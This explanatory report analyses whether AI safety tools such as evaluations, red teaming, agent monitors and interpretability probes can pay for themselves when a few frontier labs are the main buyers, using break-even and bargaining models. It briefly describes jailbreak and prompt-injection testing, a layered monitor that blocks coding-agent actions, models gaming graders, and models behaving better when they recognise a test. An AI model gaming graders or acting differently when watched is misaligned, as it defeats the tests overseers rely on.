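# Can AI safety tools pay for themselves when a few frontier developers are the main buyers?

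## What AI safety tools are, who sells them and who buys them

AI safety tools are software, test sets and methods for finding, monitoring or reducing dangerous or unwanted behaviour in artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of the models in question are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers or labs, train the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

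Developing a good safety tool takes scarce researchers and a lot of computing time, and only a few potential customers own the models that need it most. Sellers may therefore not earn back the cost of making one. This argument can be set out fairly precisely as five premises and a conclusion, but the premises are hard to understand without some idea of what is sold and who buys it.

### The tools

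An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and others measure conduct, such as whether a model deceives its user. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired the start-up Irregular to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks. Labs use the results in system cards, the documents in which they describe a new model and its risks. Irregular says in *Introducing Frontier AI Security* that OpenAI cited its evaluations in the system cards for three models, including GPT-5, and that Google DeepMind researchers have used its testing platform in their own work.

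Developers receive other evaluations as reports. When METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the finished model, a second, "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. METR ran its own suite of software tasks and wrote up the results. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication.

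An evaluator can also build a business on secret test questions. The start-up Vals AI makes tests of legal, banking, engineering and medical work. According to its *About Vals*, it keeps the test sets private so that developers cannot train their models on them, and gives away much of the software that runs the tests. These tests measure competence more than danger, but they show that the scarce good in evaluation may be the questions rather than the software, since anyone can copy the software and the questions keep their value until they leak.

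Red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model or product to find its failures, is closer to hiring experts. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, describes the work that the Israeli firm Alice does for Anthropic, Google and Cohere. Before a model's release, Alice's researchers test it with malicious prompts and agent tasks. They look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and for prompt injection, which uses hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads. The lab pays for the researchers' time and, indirectly, for the archive of harmful online material that Alice spent eight years collecting.

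Monitoring means watching a model's actions, text or internal signals during training or use. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a product that runs alongside a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and can stop an action before it happens. Fixed rules decide about 55% of actions. A cheap, fast language model then reviews the rest and passes anything suspicious, about 6% of all actions, to a stronger, more expensive model, which makes the final decision. Fewer than one action in a thousand is blocked.

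Apollo found that Watcher caught 93% of high-severity failures in its test data and added 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. Apollo made the test data by planting failures in records of real coding sessions, so the 93% may not hold for failures that agents produce on their own. Customers get software, either in a free version or under an enterprise licence. By default, Watcher uses two language models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the labs are suppliers to the monitoring business as well as possible customers.

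Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. One of its tools is the probe, which Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes as a tiny model that learns to spot the pattern of internal activity that goes with a particular concept, such as cheating on a test. Anthropic already uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user, so interpretability and monitoring overlap. The start-up Goodfire sells an interpretability product called Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes it as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs the experiments.

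### Products and services

Silico also shows why a tool's form matters. Enterprise customers pay $1,000 per seat per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer. Goodfire also sells research engagements staffed by its own engineers, which can easily reach seven figures. At $12,000 a seat each year, the company has to sell 84 seats to match one million-dollar engagement. But each additional seat adds little work for Goodfire's staff, whereas a second engagement needs a second team.

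A service business needs more staff to take on more work, because each new job costs roughly as much as the last. A product business spends nearly all its money before the first sale, and its marginal cost (the extra cost of serving one more customer) is small. A consultancy with three clients can therefore break even if each pays for the hours it uses, while a software firm with three clients may never recover its development costs, even if all three like the software.

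Few suppliers sell only products or only services. Apollo Research has turned its monitor into a product that customers can set up without a salesperson, as its *Watcher is now self-serve* announced. It also ran a pilot with OpenAI in September 2026 in which its staff attacked one of OpenAI's own monitors. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk* describes a shift in that work towards embedded evaluations, where outsiders work inside a developer with access to its internal models and records. Services also have fixed costs, as Alice's archive shows.

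Some of the work has also been hard to turn into a product. At the end of 2023, Eric, a former co-founder of the recruiting company RippleMatch, described businesses that a safety-minded founder might start in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*. He expected tests for dangerous capabilities to stay "quite manual for some time", so he thought checking companies' compliance with rules would make a better business. For red teaming, he pictured a subscription combining automated and human attacks, with demand coming in bursts.

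### The suppliers

Frontier developers themselves run most of the evaluations they disclose. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified who carried out each evaluation in 75 public system cards. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal and about 166 were done by others. The pool of outside evaluators was small, with the same organisations evaluating models from several developers, and some took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The count is a limited measure of the market because it covers only what developers choose to disclose, gives a quick test the same weight as a study lasting months, and doesn't measure spending.

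Start-ups are the most visible outside suppliers, and they have recently raised large sums from investors. Alice raised $140 million in August 2026, when its annual recurring revenue was approaching $100 million, according to Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* (2026). That revenue figure covers the whole company, which began by tracking abuse on online platforms. A month later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported on Irregular's next round. Gray Swan is another red-teaming start-up. Large consultancies have also begun to enter the market. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice.

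Start-ups also compete with organisations that do not need to charge. Non-profits such as METR compete for some of the same work, and so do universities. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) counts academic groups among the providers, including the Stanford centre behind HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. Governments run their own institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

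### The buyers

The same few companies recur among the buyers. Globes lists Irregular's customers as Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google, and two of those four are also on Alice's customer list. Smaller model makers are also buyers. Cohere, which Dina groups with the frontier labs, trains language models for business use. Globes also names Nvidia, a chipmaker that trains models, among the companies Alice helps during training.

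Labs buy outside testing partly to learn about their models, but their own teams can do much of that. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the purposes as confirming or adding evidence to safety claims, guarding against blind spots and earning trust. An in-house team cannot provide that trust, however good it is. But outside testing mostly happens when the developer invites it or commissions and pays for it, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, so the developer also controls the terms. They cite reports of limited access to models and very short deadlines. Developers may be able to dictate the price as well.

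Companies that use AI but do not train frontier models far outnumber frontier developers. They want to know whether the assistant they have bought will leak customer data or delete a database. HiddenLayer, a security company in Austin, sells to them. It raised $100 million in September 2026, and part of the money will go towards securing coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Kalkar and colleagues treat these companies as a separate market from the labs. They say the companies need tests that fit the setting in which they use a model, but rarely have the information from the developer that they would need to run them.

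Governments and researchers buy a little too. Irregular counts the British government as a partner in assessing what frontier models can do in cyberattacks. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Lukas Petersson, co-founder of the evaluation start-up Andon Labs, writes that his company sells mainly to researchers, who are pleasant customers but don't have much money.

### The argument that the cost cannot come back

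With the market laid out, the pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Developing a safety tool costs a great deal, and the cost hardly depends on how many buyers the tool finds.
2. Frontier developers are so few that they can hold the price below the share of the cost that each would have to bear.
3. Any of them can build the tool itself or use a free one.
4. Other companies do not want the same tool.
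5. Nobody else will pay, whether donor or government.

Therefore the seller does not recover the cost.

In the pessimist's argument, high development costs, buyer power and free substitutes limit what the labs will pay, and other companies and outside funders won't make up the difference. Each premise is a matter of degree, so the conclusion depends on the amounts involved. Suppose that a tool costs $10 million to develop and five labs want it. Each would have to pay $2 million. If they hold the price to $1 million, the seller is $5 million short, and a modest number of banks or software companies could cover the gap. The pessimist must therefore show that these other sources would provide almost no money, as well as that the seller has a weak bargaining position.

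The argument applies best to products. The first premise does not fully apply to a red-teaming firm that bills for its staff's time. Such a firm is more likely to struggle with irregular demand or with customers hiring its staff away.

Founders' opinions on price differ. Eric thought that the labs wanted red teaming, evaluations and data labelling, and called this a small market in which each customer might be worth a lot. Petersson sees the small number of customers as a reason to charge more. He argues that buyers have no alternative to a safety start-up, so they will haggle before walking away. This is a founder's advice, given without sales figures, and it assumes that the start-up has no rival inside or outside the lab. If a non-profit does the same job for free, which Eric had already named as the main difficulty for an evaluation business, the buyer can leave. It is therefore hard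 to assess buyer power separately from free substitutes.

Another reason for pessimism, according to Liao (2025) in *Why eval startups fail*, is that people who can design good evaluations leave for other work in model development, where they earn more and have more influence. Customers are also hard to find because they have to be technical developers. Liao had watched start-ups try to sell evaluations in every wave of generative AI, and had seen none succeed except in safety evaluation. His evidence therefore casts much more doubt on selling advice about which model is best than on selling safety tools.

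In a reply to Eric's list, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research defended the claim that other companies want something different. He imagined an organisation that sets out to evaluate the most advanced models but finds that only a few companies build them, while many others would pay well for evaluations of their own, less advanced applications. He worried that the organisation would turn to those customers for the revenue. He does not deny that the wider market exists, but he doubts that serving it would produce the tools needed for frontier models.

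BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* lends this some support, perhaps unintentionally. It lists interpretability tools and evaluation infrastructure as possible products for frontier models, and content screening, red teaming and misuse monitoring as possible products for applications. *The case for AGI safety products*, however, sets out requirements for a product that would serve both markets. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) The product must make a profit and meaningfully increase the safety of AGI, and what the seller learns from customers must improve safety at the frontier. Watcher is an obvious candidate, since a lab's coding agents and a bank's can delete the wrong files in much the same way. Interpretability tools look harder to sell to both markets, because a company that rents a model through the internet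 usually cannot see inside it.

The last premise is false if taken literally. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that philanthropies, companies and governments already fund outside evaluators. It also found that this money is concentrated in a small set of sources, more than chance would produce, so a supplier that turns to it to avoid relying on a few buyers may end up relying on a few donors. The premise is defensible if it means that outside money is too small, or too likely to stop, to cover the cost of development.

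### What counts as viable

In the strictest sense, a tool pays for itself if sales cover the costs of developing and running it and leave a profit. Revenue alone does not show that a tool meets this standard, and neither does a funding round, which shows only that investors expect profit or a buyer for their shares.

A second way to be viable is to sell the company. Investors can make a large return on a firm whose products never covered their costs if a buyer wants its staff and methods enough. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire. Such a purchase repays the cost of development, but it may also leave all other labs unable to buy the tool.

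A supplier may also last for decades without ever covering its costs from customers, if donors or the state keep paying. By this standard, a tool needs no paying customers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for this approach in evaluation. It proposes that governments fund tests of frontier models as a public good, as they fund measurement standards, and protect the institutes that run the tests from the companies being tested.

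All of these describe the supplier, which can do well even after dropping a particular tool. Hobbhahn's imagined organisation could give up on frontier models and profit from testing customer-service chatbots instead. Its investors would be satisfied, but the labs would still lack the evaluation it set out to build.

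## Development cost and the minimum installed base

Varian's *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* explains that information goods, products such as newspapers, films and programs whose value lies in their content, normally cost a lot to develop and very little to reproduce. Physical goods seldom have such lopsided costs. The closest example he gives is the microchip, for which a plant costs several billion dollars and each additional chip costs a few dollars. An earlier book by Varian and fellow economist Carl Shapiro, *Information Rules* (1998), describes how businesses with such costs compete. *Information Economy*, a textbook chapter that summarises their argument, gives the example of a newspaper, whose first copy costs far more than the second.

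A safety tool sold as a product needs enough customers to cover its development cost. That number depends on the tool's price, the cost of upkeep and how long the tool stays useful.

### The break-even formula

Suppose that a tool costs F dollars to develop and stays useful for T years. Upkeep costs U dollars a year, however many customers there are. Each customer pays p dollars a year and costs the seller c dollars a year to serve. With N customers, the seller takes in NpT dollars over the life of the tool and spends F + UT + NcT. It breaks even when

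N(p − c)T = F + UT

Dividing both sides by T and by (p − c) gives the minimum installed base, N*, which is the smallest number of customers that covers the seller's costs at a given price:

N* = (F/T + U) / (p − c)

The numerator is the tool's yearly fixed cost, which is one year's share of development plus upkeep. The denominator is the price each customer pays, p, minus the cost of serving that customer, c. If p is no higher than c, no number of customers will cover the fixed cost.

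Suppose a tool costs $20 million to build, lasts three years and needs $6 million a year in upkeep, with no interest or marginal cost. One year's share of development is $6.67 million, so the seller must take in $12.67 million a year to break even. Five labs would have to pay $2.53 million each, while 500 ordinary companies would have to pay about $25,300 each. If one buyer left, the four remaining labs would each have to pay $3.17 million, or 25% more, while the 499 remaining companies would each have to pay about $51 more.

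Both simplifications understate the price the seller needs to charge. Investors who want 20% a year on their $20 million would need about $9.5 million back each year instead of $6.67 million, which raises the price for each lab to $3.1 million. Marginal cost matters more when customers are small. Support costing $500,000 a year per lab would raise each lab's price by a fifth, but if each of the 500 companies costs $10,000 a year to find and serve, its price rises by almost two-fifths, to $35,300.

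### Critical mass and minimum efficient scale

Economists have two other ideas about how big a market must be, and neither is the same as breaking even.

Critical mass is a property of goods with network effects, which become more valuable to each user as more people use them. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro did much of the early work on these effects, and Varian explains them with the fax machine. Nobody wants a fax machine if nobody else has one, but once enough people do, others buy one too, which makes the machines more useful still. Critical mass is the number of users above which use grows by itself and below which it shrinks to nothing.

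The minimum installed base depends on the costs the seller must recover, unlike critical mass, which depends on what users are willing to pay. A free program can pass critical mass without earning any revenue. A secret test breaks even with one customer and no network effect if a lab buys it for $12.67 million a year.

Minimum efficient scale is the output at which the average cost of a unit stops falling noticeably. Software with no marginal cost never reaches it. In the example, the cost per customer is $1.27 million with ten customers, $127,000 with a hundred and $12,700 with a thousand. The cheapest arrangement is for one supplier to serve everyone, which textbooks call a natural monopoly. Varian adds that the monopolist's position is less secure than it sounds, since firms compete hard to become the biggest and rivals can overtake the leader in a fast-growing market, as happened to WordPerfect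 and Lotus.

With five buyers, though, even one rival supplier is a serious problem. Two suppliers with the costs in the example need $25.33 million a year between them. If three labs choose one supplier and two choose the other, each of the three must pay $4.22 million a year and each of the two must pay $6.33 million.

Few safety tools have strong network effects. Shared benchmarks, which are tests run on many developers' models, have some, because a score means more when there are others to compare it with. The effect is probably stronger for the software that runs the tests, since anyone who uses the same software can run a test written for it. In January METR (2026) switched from Vivaria, the evaluation software it had built for itself in 2023, to Inspect, a framework from Britain's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also runs its own evaluations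 on Inspect, and so does *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents that do scientific research. Inspect may well have passed critical mass, but it is free, so its adoption produces no sales.

Other tools may even lose value as they gain users. A secret test, for example, is more likely to leak when more people handle it. The market for reinforcement learning environments, which AI labs buy, offers some related evidence. These environments are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around this business for an Epoch AI newsletter, and two founders independently told them that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. If network effects were strong, buyers would want their rivals to use the same product, not pay extra to exclude them. The premium also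 fits the break-even formula, because a seller with one customer has to charge it roughly what four or five would have paid together.

### What an evaluation costs to build

The same interviews give the most detailed prices for the parts of an evaluation, namely tasks and environments, which a lab can use for testing as well as training. Barber and Denain heard that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 for especially complex software work. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack costs around $300,000. An evaluation with 200 tasks at $2,000 each and five environments at $300,000 each would therefore cost $1.9 million. Much of the work is quality control, because models find ways to get a high score without doing the task. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust against this.

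Expert labour costs more as the tasks get longer. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, so it pays programmers to do the tasks. It pays them at least $50 an hour (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), so a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost at least $720,000. Lee doubts that METR could find enough people even if it had the money, because many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

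Some tests also need scarce material. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Canal said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier developer dismissed the problem, telling him that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. If so, the price may fall, but flaws that a model can find so easily may be too easy for a hard test.

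An ambitious benchmark can cost millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with two people who build them. The $20 million development cost in the main example is high for a single test set, but more plausible for a monitoring or interpretability product, which may need a team of researchers and engineers for years before the first sale. A test set that costs $5 million to develop, lasts one year and needs $1 million of upkeep has to bring in $6 million, or $1.2 million from each of five labs. That is about half the price in the main example, even though development costs only a quarter as much.

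AI may also make tools cheaper to build, including for labs that build their own. Tom Adamczewski, one of the two benchmark builders, guessed that AI had doubled the speed of his own work, though he stressed how unsure he was. If AI halved the full $20 million development cost, the yearly requirement would fall only from $12.67 million to $9.33 million, because upkeep would stay the same.

### What each new model adds

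Developing a tool is a one-time cost, at least until the tool needs replacing, but the cost of running it recurs with every model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that tests AI agents, spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 attempts at tasks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used the leaderboard's records to calculate a median cost of roughly $800 for running a single agent on eight of the benchmarks.

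Those prices cover only one run of each test, and agents' results vary from run to run. Hugging Face reports that success on one customer-service benchmark fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. Running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The most expensive tests cost far more per model. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 for one pass, including grading.

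The cost of running benchmarks on frontier models has risen. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* gives the cost of running an earlier version of the index as $859 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $1,498 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder reported that by June 2026 a full run cost $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 for Claude Fable 5. Part of the rise comes from changes to the index. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, cost about $2,200 to run on Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

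Cheaper methods work best on simple tests. Hugging Face reports that question-and-answer benchmarks can shrink by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, because a few questions account for most of the differences. For agents, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead tries to predict the outcome of an attempt before the agent has finished. It notes that a single pass over a software benchmark can cost from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and that a development team may need dozens of passes.

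*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that the price of a given level of ability falls quickly, but estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Safety evaluators gain little from the fall in price, because a warning is most useful when the ability is new and the model is still expensive to run.

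Labour is also a recurring cost. METR runs each model about 1,000 times to estimate the length of software task it can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff must first work out how to get the best performance from the model, then repair broken runs and check suspicious successes by hand. The process takes at least one to two weeks. METR published results for five versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and April 2026, so evaluating one lab's models can require this work several times a year.

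These costs enter the formula as upkeep if a company tests public models and sells the results to everyone, and as marginal cost if it tests each customer's own models. Suppose a lab has six models a year and each needs a repeated set of runs at about $36,000 (the leaderboard's $320,000 divided by nine). This adds $213,000, or about 8%, to the lab's yearly price of $2.53 million. Computing costs on this scale can be too high for a university, but they are a minor part of the bill for a company selling to labs.

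### How long a tool lasts

The base example assumes that the tool lasts three years, but many benchmarks don't last that long. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), an analysis of 60 benchmarks, defines a test as saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says that early image-recognition benchmarks drove progress for years, but the cycle now takes months. It recommends that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test, because a test on which the best model already scores 80% leaves little room to measure improvement.

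Changes to the Intelligence Index show how quickly tests can be replaced. According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of hard command-line tasks, entered the index in September 2025. A newer version replaced it after nine months, in June 2026, and another replaced that one after three months, in September. Five of the nine tests in the index in November 2026 had not been there in any form in January. These tests measure general ability, and a test can leave an index for reasons other than saturation. However, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave saturation as the reason for removing IFBench, a test of how well models follow instructions, after ten months.

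METR's experience is closer to safety testing. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks in its test suite that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A few weeks later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the larger suite as "now nearly saturated". By May, METR was warning that the suite gave unreliable results for models that could do tasks of more than 16 hours. The suite could still measure weaker models, but frontier labs would pay chiefly for a test of their newest model, so a test may stop selling while it is still scientifically useful.

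Tests of conduct can also fail because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The METR report says that models are typically aware of being tested and do behave better. A test may then produce excellent scores without measuring what its buyer wants to know. METR is considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy but is unsure whether they are feasible. Such simulations would also raise development costs.

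Tools that examine a model's internals depend on how the model works. Each new model usually requires retraining a probe, a recurring cost. A change in architecture, the basic design of the network, may require redesigning the tool. In November 2026 the developer Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly. A tool designed for models that use each layer once might need substantial changes before researchers could use it to explain such a model.

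Evaluation software can last longer than the tests that run on it. METR used Vivaria for more than two years, until a good free alternative replaced it. A product that combines a lasting platform with shorter-lived tests therefore has no single lifetime T. Suppose that $12 million of the $20 million goes into a platform that lasts three years and $8 million into tests that last one. The yearly requirement is then $4 million for the platform, $8 million for tests and $6 million for upkeep. That totals $18 million, so each of the five labs must pay $3.6 million a year.

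If the whole tool lasts only one year and the rest of the base example is unchanged, the yearly requirement rises to $26 million, as the table shows.

| Useful life | Revenue needed per year | Price for each of 5 labs | Price for each of 4 labs | Price for each of 500 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $12.67 million | $2.53 million | $3.17 million | $25,300 |
| 2 years | $16 million | $3.2 million | $4 million | $32,000 |
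| 1 year | $26 million | $5.2 million | $6.5 million | $52,000 |
| 6 months | $46 million | $9.2 million | $11.5 million | $92,000 |

Cutting a tool's useful life from three years to one slightly more than doubles the price. If the price stayed at $2.53 million, the seller would need 11 labs, more than the handful that exist. A short life can also outweigh a low development cost. A tool that costs $10 million to develop and lasts one year needs $16 million a year, more than a $20 million tool that lasts three years. The useful life, T, only starts when the tool is ready for sale, so progress in AI during development can shorten it. Before releasing MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model rebuilds an existing program without seeing its code, Adamczewski's team found that AI models could already do many of its early tasks.

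The two benchmark builders in the Epoch AI discussion are less worried about saturation. Adamczewski argues that knowing what AI can do becomes more important as AI becomes more powerful, so buyers may accept higher costs. If every other benchmark had saturated, the one team with a working test could charge a great deal. His colleague Greg Burnham adds that expensive tests can last. GPQA, a set of science questions that several experts checked, appeared at the end of 2023 and in his view saturated only in the winter of 2025. Burnham also recommends releasing a small test first and extending it only if models fail, which limits the loss if the test is too easy.

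A test can be worth more to society or to the field as a whole than its seller earns from it, because the seller recovers only what its customers pay. If a test warns the public about a dangerous model, much of the benefit goes to people who didn't buy the test, so its price can stay low even as it becomes more valuable.

### Revenue and the number of customers

The "minimum installed base" for a tool is a minimum amount of revenue, or more exactly of revenue minus the cost of serving customers, rather than a minimum number of users. In the base example, one lab paying $12.67 million a year brings in about as much revenue as 500 companies paying $25,300 each. The number of customers still matters because it affects risk and the price each customer will accept. If five labs pay equally, losing one removes 20% of revenue at once, and there may be no sixth lab to replace it.

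A seller can collect at most the sum of what all its customers are willing to pay. Even if that sum would cover the tool's cost, a seller that charges every customer the same price may not collect enough of it. Suppose that five labs would pay at most $5 million, $4 million, $2 million, $1 million and $1 million a year for the tool in the base example. Together they value it at $13 million, slightly more than it costs to provide. The best single price is $4 million, at which two labs buy and the seller collects $8 million, for a loss of $4.67 million a year.

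Software firms can earn more from the same customers by charging them different prices, selling several versions of a product, or bundling products. Varian illustrates bundling with two customers. One would pay $120 for a word processor and $100 for a spreadsheet, and the other the reverse. Sold separately, the programs earn most at $100 each, which brings in $400. Sold together for $220, they bring in $440. A company with an evaluation and a monitor could gain in the same way if the labs that valued one most valued the other least.

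With only five customers, a seller can negotiate a separate price with each. But to collect the full $13 million, it would have to learn the most each lab would pay, and every lab has a reason to understate that amount.

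## What a small number of buyers does to price and investment

Economists call a market with few buyers an oligopsony. In the textbook model, many small sellers offer the same good, such as raw milk, and each large buyer knows that buying less will push the market price down. This model fits safety tools poorly because they have no market price. Each tool is different, and the lab and supplier negotiate each contract. Economists treat such cases as bilateral bargaining, in which the price depends on what each side would do without a deal.

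### How buyer and seller split the gain

Let v be what the tool is worth to one buyer for a year, meaning the most it would pay rather than go without the tool or use the next best option. Serving that buyer costs the seller c. Any price between c and v leaves both sides better off, so the gain they have to divide is v − c. If the seller gets a share β (beta) of the gain, the price is

p = c + β(v − c)

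When β is 0, the seller only covers the cost of serving that customer. When β is 1, the buyer pays everything the tool is worth to it. The cost of development does not appear in the formula, because neither side can undo it by refusing to sign. It matters only for whether the resulting price is high enough. Putting this price into the break-even formula gives the smallest share that covers the seller's costs with N customers:

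β* = (F/T + U) / N(v − c)

The tool in the base example needs $12.67 million a year in revenue to break even, and serving another customer adds no cost. Suppose five labs each value it at $4 million a year. If the seller and each lab split that value evenly, the price is $2 million and revenue is $10 million, which leaves the seller $2.67 million short. The seller needs 63% of the value to break even. If supporting each lab costs $500,000 a year, the gain from each sale falls to $3.5 million, and the seller needs 72% of it.

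The value v can matter more than how the seller and the labs split it. If a free tool already gives each lab $3 million of that $4 million benefit, the paid tool adds only $1 million per lab. Even if the seller captured that whole gain from all five labs, it would collect only $5 million.

Patience affects how a buyer and seller split the gains from a deal. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two parties who take turns making offers and both lose from delay, and found that the more patient side gets the larger share. A start-up with nine months of cash is usually less patient than a lab, though a lab with a model to release next week may be in more of a hurry than its supplier.

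How a lab organises its purchasing probably affects the prices it pays too. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reports that at some labs, individual teams or researchers often sign their own contracts with training-data start-ups, while at others, such as OpenAI, a central team manages the suppliers. A researcher who needs something quickly and is spending the company's money is unlikely to bargain as hard as a central team that knows what every supplier charges.

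Labs are also rivals. A lab that refuses a useful tool has to consider that a competitor may buy it, and labs that agreed to hold down the price would risk breaking competition law. So each lab has some power over the seller because there are few buyers, but the labs won't necessarily act as a single buyer.

### Hold-up after the money is spent

A seller's bargaining position weakens once it has built the tool. The economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained why in 1978, using the example of a printing press. The owner charges a publisher $5,500 a day, which covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to run it. The next best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment by almost $2,000 a day, and the owner would still do better to keep it as a customer. Economists call this hold-up. A second publisher willing to pay $5,500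 would remove the threat.

The economist Oliver Williamson called such investments specific because they lose much of their value outside one relationship. He pointed out that a buyer and a seller may each have many possible partners before the investment but depend on each other afterward.

Once the seller in the base example has spent its $20 million, closing the tool down would recover none of that money and save only the upkeep of $6 million a year, or $1.2 million per lab. The seller is therefore better off accepting any price above $1.2 million a year from each lab than closing, although it needs $2.53 million to recover its investment. At $2 million each, it would have $4 million a year left after upkeep and would recover $12 million of its $20 million over the tool's three-year life.

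One lab acting alone can push the price lower still. If the other four already pay enough to keep the tool running, a fifth customer adds nothing to upkeep, and the seller gains from any payment at all. So the price depends on when the seller negotiates and with whom, even if the two sides always split the gain evenly:

| How the parties settle the price | Price per lab | Yearly revenue | Compared with the $12.67 million needed |
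|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab separately, after development | $2 million | $10 million | $2.67 million short |
| All five together, after development | $2.6 million | $13 million | $0.33 million over |
| All five together, before development | $3.27 million | $16.33 million | $3.67 million over |

If the seller negotiates with all five labs at once after developing the tool, it can threaten to shut the tool down, so the labs must cover the tool's upkeep before dividing the rest of the gain. If they negotiate before development, the seller can refuse to build it, so the labs must cover the full cost.

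Investors will not fund the tool if they expect the seller to negotiate with each lab separately after development, even though the five labs would have valued it at $60 million over three years and it would have cost $38 million to build and maintain. The labs lose too, because they never get a tool they would have paid for.

The danger grows the more closely a tool is tailored to one buyer. A probe made for a single lab's model has only one possible customer. The owner of a red-teaming platform that can attack any chatbot can turn down a bad offer because many other customers could use it.

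### Contracts and shared investment

A long contract signed before development fixes the price while the seller can still decide not to build the test. Five three-year contracts at $2.53 million a year would be enough in the base example. But many tests don't stay useful for three years, and a lab has little reason to commit to one that its models may outgrow in ten months. The lab could instead order a steady supply of new tests, but then the contract has to define what counts as a good test before anyone has designed it.

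Labs also seem to value their freedom to leave. When Google decided to stop using the training-data company Scale AI, it could do so quickly because of how such contracts are structured, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' revenue, reports in its profile *Surge AI* that this rival of Scale has long-term contracts with labs but charges by usage. A long contract may guarantee little revenue if the customer can order less.

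Payment in advance protects the seller more completely. Each lab could pay $4 million before development and $1.2 million a year for upkeep afterwards. But the labs would then risk paying for a poor tool. Paying in instalments as the seller delivers working parts would divide the risk between the labs and the seller.

The semiconductor industry offers a successful case of co-investment, in which customers share the cost of development. In 2012 the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines that print circuits on silicon, wanted to develop two expensive technologies. One used extreme ultraviolet light to print finer circuits, and the other handled larger, 450-millimetre wafers. Intel, TSMC and Samsung, three of its largest customers, committed €1.38 billion to its research over five years. They also bought 23% of its shares for about €3.85 billion, with very limited voting rights.

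ASML returned the money its customers paid for shares to its existing shareholders, so it was the research payments that helped fund development. The shares meant that if ASML later charged high prices for a machine nobody else could make, those customers would get some of the profit back as owners. ASML could still sell the machines to other chip makers.

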